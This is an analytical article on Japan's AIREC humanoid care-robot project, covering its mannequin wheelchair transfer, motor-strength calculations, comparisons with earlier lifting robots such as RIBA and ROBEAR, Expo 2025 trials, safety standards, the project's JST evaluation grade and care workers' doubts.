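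Policies trained with these pushes held the person more tightly. The left hand moved from the middle of the back to over the left shoulder, and the robot drew the body closer to its chest. The reward didn't directly encourage a tighter grip. Gripping tighter makes sense as a way to avoid dropping someone, but the reward included no penalty for pressing too hard. In the project's rolling experiment, a hand on the shoulder hurt some of the healthy volunteers.

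### What the real robot did

The physical test took place in a replica bedroom with an adjustable hospital bed and a standard wheelchair. The mannequin was a PVC medical training model, 155 cm tall and 15 kg, dressed in jeans and a jumper. Its joints moved realistically, but the researchers loosely wrapped its wrists together and its knees together to simplify the task. They tried two wheelchair positions, one facing the head of the bed and one at the foot facing away. In both, the robot had to turn the mannequin 90 degrees as well as carry it.

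Dry-AIREC slid its arms under the mannequin, lifted it, carried it to the wheelchair, put it down and withdrew. The robot ran open loop, replaying movements the researchers had recorded while running the policy in simulation. It could not adjust those movements in response to what it sensed, so if the mannequin had slipped, only an emergency stop would have interrupted them.

Replaying the same movement did not always produce the same outcome. Miller and colleagues report both successes and failures but do not say how many of each. The test shows that the robot can physically perform the movement, but not how reliably, and the researchers say it is not a full closed-loop hardware validation.

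Getting even this far took several adjustments:

- The real robot's impedance controller behaved differently from the simulated one, and the gap grew with speed. The researchers replayed the movements at 10 steps a second instead of 30, so a 10-second transfer took about 30 seconds. Slowing a movement to a third also cuts its accelerations to a ninth, which helps with balance.
- The robot stops if its zero-moment point, roughly the point on the floor where its weight and acceleration balance, leaves a 12 cm square. If the combined centre of mass were 1 m high and directly above the middle of the square, a sideways acceleration of about 0.6 m/s² would be enough to trigger a stop. The researchers ended simulated attempts that broke this rule, with a penalty of 1,000 points.
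- In simulation the wheelchair could not move, so the policy learned to push against it. A real chair would have tipped over. The researchers enlarged the simulated chair's collision surfaces to keep the robot away from it.
- They measured the mannequin limb by limb, and placed the bed, chair and mannequin to match the simulation.

The researchers could not eliminate the safety stops that the robot triggers when a joint exceeds its torque or position-error limit. The robot often stopped this way while lowering the mannequin into the chair, even though the mannequin weighed less than half the robot's maximum payload. A higher seat would help, because reaching down to the 45 cm seat forced a compromise between holding the mannequin securely and staying balanced.

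The contrast between the physical test and the simulated results is rather awkward for the paper's argument. On the real robot, Miller and colleagues' method reproduced a fixed trajectory, which is what they criticise imitation learning for, because it limits the response to an unpredictable person. The network that Miyake and colleagues trained from demonstrations, however, used live readings to raise a mannequin. Reinforcement learning may still prove better at reacting to a moving patient, but the physical test did not test this.

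### Whether it was the first

Miller and colleagues claim that, to their knowledge, their robot was the first humanoid to transfer a medical mannequin from a bed to a wheelchair with no human intervention during the movement. The claim depends on all of these qualifications, because Japanese robots had moved real people long before.

The research institute RIKEN developed the best-known series of lifting robots. Its RI-MAN could lift only 35 kg, so its 2006 demonstration used a human-sized doll, according to Reuters' *JAPAN* (2009). Miller and colleagues include RI-MAN among the first robots to transfer humans, which seems to be a mistake. RI-MAN's successor, RIBA, could move a person of up to 61 kg from a bed to a wheelchair and back, and RIKEN's *New robot to reduce burden on care facilities* (2009) called it the first robot able to do so. A caregiver stood beside RIBA and directed it by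 touching its skin. Toshiharu Mukai, who led the team, told Reuters that a human could better judge the safety and timing of a lift.

Later models still relied on a caregiver. 凤凰网 describes RIBA-II as lifting a patient independently in 2011, but RIKEN (2011) emphasised guidance by touch for that robot too. RIKEN's *The strong robot with the gentle touch* (2015) introduced the last model in the line, ROBEAR, which could lift 80 kg. It needed a person to guide its arm or operate a tablet, according to CIO's *Japan's teddy bear nurse robot gets a softer touch*.

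Sugano's own TWENDY-ONE helped a volunteer out of bed and into his chair at its 2007 demonstration, Lytle reported in *Robot aid combines strength with sensitivity*. The NZ Herald described the robot as strong enough to support people while they sat up and stood. The person was therefore probably doing part of the work, which makes the task different from carrying a limp body.

| Robot | What it moved | What people did during the movement |
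|---|---|---|
| RI-MAN, 2006 | A human-sized doll | Helped with key steps, according to Miller and colleagues |
| TWENDY-ONE, 2007 | A volunteer, supported out of bed | Helped with key steps, according to Miller and colleagues |
| RIBA, 2009 | People of up to 61 kg | A caregiver directed it by touch |
| ROBEAR, 2015 | People, with an 80 kg limit | Someone guided its arm or used a tablet |
| Dry-AIREC, 2026 | A 15 kg mannequin | Nothing, after arranging the scene |

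The claim to be first is probably correct as worded. The robot worked without a caregiver's help, but it lifted a much lighter load than earlier robots did. The researchers also did some of the caregiver's work beforehand by wrapping the knees together, whereas people had lifted the patient's legs for earlier robots.

### How much stronger the robot needs to be

Miller and colleagues name motor strength as one of two barriers to lifting a real person. They calculate that holding a 50 kg person half a metre away requires about 375 newton-metres (Nm) from each shoulder motor, including the weight of a 25 kg arm. Dry-AIREC's motors have a rating of 220 Nm. The torque needed to hold a mass m at a horizontal distance r is

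τ = m g r

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Rounding g to 10 m/s², (50 + 25) × 10 × 0.5 = 375 Nm. This puts the whole person on each shoulder, although the robot has two. If the arms shared the load equally, each would hold 25 kg of the person plus its own 25 kg, and would need (25 + 25) × 9.81 × 0.5, or about 245 Nm.

The equal split also fits better with the robot's stated payload limit of 35 kg. Under the paper's calculation, 220 Nm would support a person of only about 20 kg, while with the load shared equally it would support about 40 kg.

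The shoulders need to be about 11% stronger to hold a 50 kg person, not 70%. That is the minimum for holding the person still with the load shared evenly. Real lifts need more because they involve acceleration and uneven weight. For a 70 kg person, the same calculation gives about 294 Nm per shoulder. But an arm's own weight acts closer to the shoulder than the hands do, which reduces the requirement. Miller and colleagues point out that stronger motors already exist. These motors would probably make the robot heavier, though, and the balance limits and the low wheelchair seat would remain.

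### Safety without a caregiver

The other barrier is safety, which Miller and colleagues consider more fundamental. Even after a thousand good simulated lifts, a typical neural-network policy comes with no guarantee that a small change, such as an elbow in a slightly unusual position, won't produce a dangerous action. Methods that plan movements from an explicit model can offer firmer guarantees, but they need an accurate model of a person who may do something unexpected. The researchers suggest combining the two approaches and using controllers that limit how hard the robot can press.

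Dry-AIREC also has no whole-body sense of touch. Its policy needs the precise positions of the person's shoulders, thighs and waist. A simulator supplies these exactly, but a real robot would have to find them while its own arms and the bedding block its cameras. Touch sensors would detect a slipping body or a painful pressure point that the cameras missed. RIBA already had touch sensors across its arms in 2009, and RIBA-II could estimate a person's weight from touch alone. Dry-AIREC lacks this information even though, unlike those robots, it works without a caregiver beside it.

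### A humanoid or a hoist

A hoist can already lift people who are too heavy for Dry-AIREC, so the case for a humanoid depends on other advantages. Sugano argues for one versatile machine, and Miller and colleagues add that any improvement in its sensing and control could benefit many care tasks at once. They also suggest that a humanoid could eventually accompany someone away from the bedside, over rough ground or on an aeroplane. Dry-AIREC has a wheeled base and is still far from being able to do either.

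Their more practical argument is about staffing. Care workers know the risks of lifting people by hand but still do it because they are short of colleagues and time. A hoist reduces the effort but still needs an operator. An autonomous robot could let a disabled person get up without waiting for a caregiver. This is a good reason for automating transfers, but not necessarily for having a robot carry the person in its arms.

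A robot could operate the hoist instead. *CART-MPC* (2025) takes this approach, drawing on how human caregivers use assistive devices, and focuses on tying a sling's strap to the hooks. Straps are soft and change shape, so tying them is still difficult, but it requires dexterity more than strength. This would suit Dry-AIREC better, since the hoist would bear the weight. Miller and colleagues do not compare their robot with a hoist on time, cost or safety.

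Many people who need care don't need to be carried. In *Development of the world’s first robot for cracking an egg*, Iwata recalls that the TWENDY-ONE team designed its robot to help people get up and stand by themselves, with less support as they improved. He notes that more than half of the elderly people who needed care were at level 2 or below on Japan's scale of care needs. Carrying them to the wheelchair could take away movement they can still manage. Helping them stand would need less strength from the robot, but the robot would have to respond continuously to what the person was doing, so it couldn't just replay a movement.

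## Demonstrations, field trials, surveys and official evaluation

The project demonstrated and tested robots outside the laboratory, but in the clearest case of patients taking part, robots other than AIREC guided them around a clinic. The official evaluators still gave the project their top grade, although its list of final demonstrations leaves out two of the care tasks in its 2025 milestone.

### In front of the public

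In February 2025, Dry-AIREC turned a man from his back onto his side in a Waseda laboratory, with one hand at his knee and the other at his shoulder. Reuters' *AI robots may hold key to nursing Japan's ageing population* (2025) calls the movement gentle. Its photo caption indicates that the man was a researcher, so he presumably knew what to expect and could have told the operators to stop. The same kind of roll hurt some volunteers in the project's own trials.

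Sugano said AIREC was special because it could touch people safely and adjust to their spontaneous movements, according to a Reuters video report on the same demonstration, *Aging Japan turns to AI robots to care for older people* (2025). His claim goes beyond what the published experiments showed, since even the sock-dressing study left handling unexpected foot movements for later work.

Sugano's forecasts differ between the two reports. In the written one, he does not expect AIREC to be ready for care and medical facilities until around 2030, at an initial price of at least 10 million yen (about $67,000). In the video report, he expects use to begin by 2040, with mass production lowering the price later. The dates are compatible if 2030 means the first trials in working facilities, and the project's English slides from JST do describe a robot being "tested and operated" in homes and nursing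 homes by then. Tamon Miyake, who worked on the lifting and sock experiments, said in BBC News' *Japan is facing a dementia crisis* (December 2025) that humanoids would need at least five more years before they could interact safely with people. He said they would need sensors over the whole body and a way to adapt to each person.

Expo 2025 in Osaka was a harder test because the robots had to keep working for 12 days that August, in front of about 1,400 visitors a day. Visitors could feel Dry-AIREC's arm yield, watch it put on socks and perform an ultrasound scan, or try driving AIREC-Basic. According to Sugano's final report, AIREC-Basic performed about 6,000 clothes-folding operations with a 90% success rate.

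That is about 500 operations and 50 failures a day. The report doesn't define an operation, and the definition matters a lot. If each operation was a whole garment, a 90% success rate would be useful, because a badly folded shirt does no harm. If a shirt took four operations and failures were independent, only about 66% of shirts would be folded correctly (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). Under either definition, this is the project's best evidence that a robot can keep working for days. By comparison, Miyake's main lifting experiment included 60 trials of its best network. The final report gives no success rate for the socks at the Expo.

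### Conversation during care

Dry-AIREC also talked while putting on socks at the Expo. Shogo Okada's group at the Japan Advanced Institute of Science and Technology originally built its dialogue system for raising someone from lying to sitting. The system uses torque, contact and joint-angle readings to determine whether the robot is preparing, lifting, or supporting the person after the lift. It then generates a reply intended to suit that stage and what the person has said.

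The group tested the two parts separately. The stage recogniser was 90% accurate in cross-validation, in which the group repeatedly trained it on part of the data from six trials and tested it on the rest. The group also generated 20 replies for each combination of stages, and two raters judged whether they were appropriate. The share judged appropriate was 95% during preparation, 88% during lifting and 95% afterwards.

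Sugano's report gives the worst rate of conversational breakdown as 12%, against a target of no more than 20%. It assigns this figure to the last stage, but that doesn't fit the 95% success rate there. The figure does match the lifting stage, so the stage label is probably a mistake.

The sample is small enough that the true rate could be above the target. Five breakdowns in 40 responses, for example, would give a 95% confidence interval extending to about 27%. An average also counts an awkward remark about the weather the same as a wrong reply to "that hurts" during a lift, which could be dangerous. A separate rule that stops the arms whenever someone complains of pain would probably improve safety more than a better average.

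The group later adapted the system to sock dressing. The final report says conversations continued without breaking down, but not how many there were or who took part.

### Clinics and care facilities

Some of the project's other trials took place in working hospitals, clinics and care facilities. The table draws on the final report and Sugano's earlier progress report, which covers work up to fiscal 2022.

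| Task | Robot | Setting and participants |
|---|---|---|
| Guiding people to examinations | Prototype or existing robots, models not named | 35 demonstrations with hospital visitors by fiscal 2022; later, patients having health checks at a clinic |
| Leading goods carts and powered wheelchairs | Dry-AIREC | A hospital; patients' involvement not stated |
| Exercise sessions and conversation | AIREC | A nursing facility; participants not described |
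| Delivering medicine | Robot not named | A care facility; residents' involvement not stated |
| Taking a pulse | Dry-AIREC | Working system; no patient trial described |
| Ultrasound scanning | Dry-AIREC | Conditions like those of a clinical examination; person or object scanned not stated |

The guidance trials have the clearest evidence of patient involvement. They tested whether a robot could find its way, recognise people and explain an examination, and helped the researchers work out what "gentle" guidance would require. They provide little evidence about whether Dry-AIREC could safely hold the same patients.

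The medicine system was designed to prevent mistakes. Its software checks that the right patient gets the right drug and dose, in the right way and at the right time, and a robot then delivers the medicine. The researchers also worked on a way to check that the person had swallowed it. According to the final report, they examined the system's usefulness in the care-facility trial, but the report includes no error rate, with or without the robot.

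To take a pulse, Dry-AIREC recognises the person, talks to them, takes their arm and rests a finger on the wrist. The plan is to use the reading to predict a sudden decline in health. For ultrasound, the robot holds the probe in a special hand and uses impedance control and feedback from the image to adjust how hard it presses. Sugano says the images were clear but doesn't say how often they would have been good enough for a diagnosis. Both tasks involve much smaller forces than lifting, so they could plausibly reach patients sooner.

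At Yu, a care facility, researchers installed cameras and laser scanners in the shared space to record how staff helped residents. They sorted the help by whether it involved no contact, light contact or force. This is useful preparation for a robot because it shows what care staff do, including how much of their help involves no lifting.

### Public acceptance and safety rules

Toshie Takahashi's group at Waseda surveyed about 10,000 people in Japan, the United States and the United Kingdom about their acceptance of AI robots, and also conducted interviews. The final report calls the survey preliminary, gives no findings and lists the data as unreleased. The report therefore doesn't show whether people would want AIREC to touch them, or whether opinion differs between the three countries. The missing findings matter because Goal 3's original target for 2030 depended on how comfortable people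 felt around robots.

The group used its research to draft principles for developing smart robots and to create an ethical risk assessment. According to a later progress report by Sugano, the assessment covers physical, psychological, privacy and environmental risks in care, convenience stores and housework. The group and the engineers turned it into a checklist with responses for each level of risk. They applied the checklist to the Expo demonstrations, interviewed people there, and expanded its coverage of psychological risks.

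Etsuko Kobayashi's group at the University of Tokyo compared the project's plans with existing standards, including ISO 13482, the international safety standard for service robots. The group imagined AIREC leading someone through a care facility by the hand. Even this simple task raised several problems:

- The robot might lose power, or the person might fall.
- Rubbing and sideways forces could damage fragile skin.
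- The robot could malfunction, or the person might misunderstand what it was doing.

The group concluded that current standards don't deal adequately with robots that support people through contact, serve elderly people or operate medical equipment. AIREC is supposed to do all three. In response, the researchers set up a committee within the Robotics Society of Japan to write recommendations for general-purpose robots that carry medical devices, using ultrasound as the main example. One issue is whether such a robot legally becomes a medical device itself.

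A manufacturer normally assesses a machine's risks before use, assuming that people will use it as intended, and the user then accepts whatever risk remains. Kenta Kuwana's group at Tokyo Denki University argues that this won't work for AIREC, because a person's strength, body or understanding may change. The robot would have to reassess the risk and get the person's agreement as it worked.

This conclusion was based mostly on reasoning backwards from the robot's intended future uses, but work in a care facility supported part of it. The group found that for some care tasks, AIREC could not both perform the movement and assess the person's condition. Separate sensors in the room would have to do the assessment, and other systems would have to check the robot and those sensors. A care home might therefore need to buy and maintain much more equipment than one robot, which somewhat weakens the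 argument for a single machine. It is also difficult to get a person's agreement on the spot when they have dementia and may not understand the question.

### The top grade and the 2025 milestone

At meetings on 8 and 9 September 2025, Toshio Fukuda, then programme director of Goal 3, evaluated the eight projects due to end that November. Sugano's project received an S, the highest grade, meaning it carried out a sound plan and achieved more than expected. JST's *令和7年度プロジェクト外部評価（事後評価）について（目標３）* highlights AIREC's combination of delicacy and strength, and its high success rates with little training data.

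Four of the other seven projects also received an S, one received an A and two received a B. AIREC's grade was therefore common, though the evaluators were willing to mark projects down. They gave one of the Bs to a project on construction robots because some of its work had apparently got no further than identifying problems.

The evaluation was only partly independent. Fukuda had directed the programme he was grading. The list of evaluators includes 14 other people, among them Hironori Kasahara, who was a professor in the same Waseda faculty as Sugano. The document doesn't record whether members withdrew from discussions of their own institutions' projects. None of this shows that the grade was unfair, but it is a reason to compare the grade with what the robots did.

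| Part of the 2025 milestone | What the final report describes |
|---|---|
| Help with laundry | AIREC-Basic removed clothes from a washing machine and folded them |
| Help with cooking | Dry-AIREC made scrambled eggs |
| Transfer to or from a wheelchair | No transfer; Dry-AIREC helped people sit up, turn over and stand |
| Help with eating | No feeding trial; the team worked on a hand intended for this and other tasks |
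| Health monitoring with reassuring communication | Dry-AIREC took a pulse, and the team built dialogue systems |
| A body closer to human muscles and circulation | Separate parts, not yet combined |

Sugano says the robots carried out the various tasks in the milestone and that the project properly achieved its plan. But the final demonstrations in July 2025, held for about 50 people including Fukuda and other evaluators, included neither a wheelchair transfer nor help with eating. Elsewhere in the report, Dry-AIREC guides a powered wheelchair through a hospital but doesn't lift anyone into it. The mannequin transfer came only in November 2026, a year after the project ended.

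The S grade is easier to defend as a judgement of the research than as a finding that the project met its milestone. The team produced 120 papers, and its cooking and laundry results were strong. But JST's explanation of the grade does not mention wheelchair transfer or help with eating, the two care tasks named most clearly in the milestone.

A separate review of Goal 3 as a whole was less favourable. Five outside experts, from companies and research institutes in Japan and abroad, met in October 2025, and a JST governing committee considered their views in November. JST's *令和7年度プログラム外部評価（中間評価）について（目標3）* gives Goal 3 the overall rating used for programmes whose milestones are partly in doubt, or whose results have fallen short for reasons such as circumstances beyond their control. The reviewers praised many individual technologies, including work introduced into care settings. They mainly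 criticised the projects for working largely on their own and not integrating their results as well as they should have by the fifth year. They also found too little of the "co-evolution" of AI and robots that gives Goal 3 its name.

Some of these criticisms apply to AIREC, though they weren't directed at it specifically. Sugano's team never combined the parts of its fluid-driven body, and he reports that its robots at different sites were still collecting data separately. The team has published its deep predictive learning software, with example data and trained weights, since 2023. But by the end of the project it had not released AIREC's own training data, trained models or control programs, which makes its results harder for others to check. At 4.17 billion yen, Sugano's project was the third most expensive of the eleven that Goal 3 funded in its first five years.

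### What care workers and outside researchers expect

Care homes have good reason to want the robot to work, because the care sector had one applicant for every 4.25 jobs in December 2024. Takashi Miyamoto, a director of the care-home operator Zenkoukai, told Reuters that "we are barely keeping our heads above water". He saw no reason to reject robots once someone had properly assessed their safety. He thought people might be reluctant at first but would eventually have to use them.

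Takaki Ito, who works at one of Zenkoukai's facilities, told Reuters that a robot like AIREC would be very helpful, but worried that it might not reproduce the warmth between residents and staff or the ability to read a situation. Yukiko Namekata, an 89-year-old resident, paused when asked about a robot care worker, then said, "Isn't it a little too early for that?" These views come from a company that has embraced new technology, so care homes in general may be more sceptical.

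James Wright, a visiting professor at Queen Mary University of London, gives a more detailed reason for doubt. He spent seven months watching staff use three robots in a Japanese care home: HUG, which helps a caregiver lift someone; Paro, a robotic seal for people with dementia; and Pepper, a small humanoid that led exercises. He told the BBC's *These robots can clean, exercise* that he had expected overworked staff to adopt the robots easily. Instead, they spent so much time cleaning, charging and fixing the robots that after several weeks they used them less and less.

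Each robot also had its own problems. Staff kept having to move HUG out of residents' way, one resident became so attached to Paro that it caused distress, and people struggled to see or hear Pepper. The developers replied that HUG had become more compact, that clinical trials supported Paro's benefits and that Pepper's software had changed substantially.

Other care homes seem to have had similar experiences. A Japanese care-industry newspaper reported in March 2022 that quite a few managers had turned against care robots after buying them, because the benefits were disappointing and staff wouldn't use them. Keiji Adachi, a consultant on a health ministry programme, told the newspaper that managers needed the right expectations, since robots could not yet replace care entirely.

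AIREC might avoid some of these problems. It can drive itself out of the way, and one versatile robot could mean fewer machines to charge and clean. But it weighs 150 kg, and if it breaks down, the care home loses help with several tasks at once. The project's published trials don't record how much staff time the robot needs, which could matter as much as the success rate to a care home deciding whether to buy one.

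Some people might prefer a robot for intimate care because it would spare them embarrassment in front of a caregiver, while others might find it degrading. In April 2026 the Asahi Shimbun featured AIREC in an article about finding the right "sense of distance" between people and robots in care and help with toileting, according to Sugano Lab's *AIREC was introduced on Asahi Shinbun* (2026). The question has become more pressing now that Ogata's successor project has chosen diaper changing as its main task for 2030. Takahashi's survey could help answer it if it covered particular tasks and the team released the answers.

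In response to such concerns, Miyake says robots should "supplement, not substitute, human caregivers". He told BBC News that they might take over some tasks, but their main role would be to help both caregivers and patients. Other developers and care companies argue that robots would give staff more time with residents.

Wright doubts that this would happen. He told the BBC that care robots would make economic sense only if operators paid staff less and built larger, standardised homes where robots could work easily. Minimum-wage staff would then look after the machines that cared for residents. His seven months in one care home cannot establish that operators would behave this way. But if robots did save time, an operator could respond by employing fewer people. A long trial in a working care home could test both claims by recording staffing levels, and how much time staff spent with residents,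 before and after the robot arrived.
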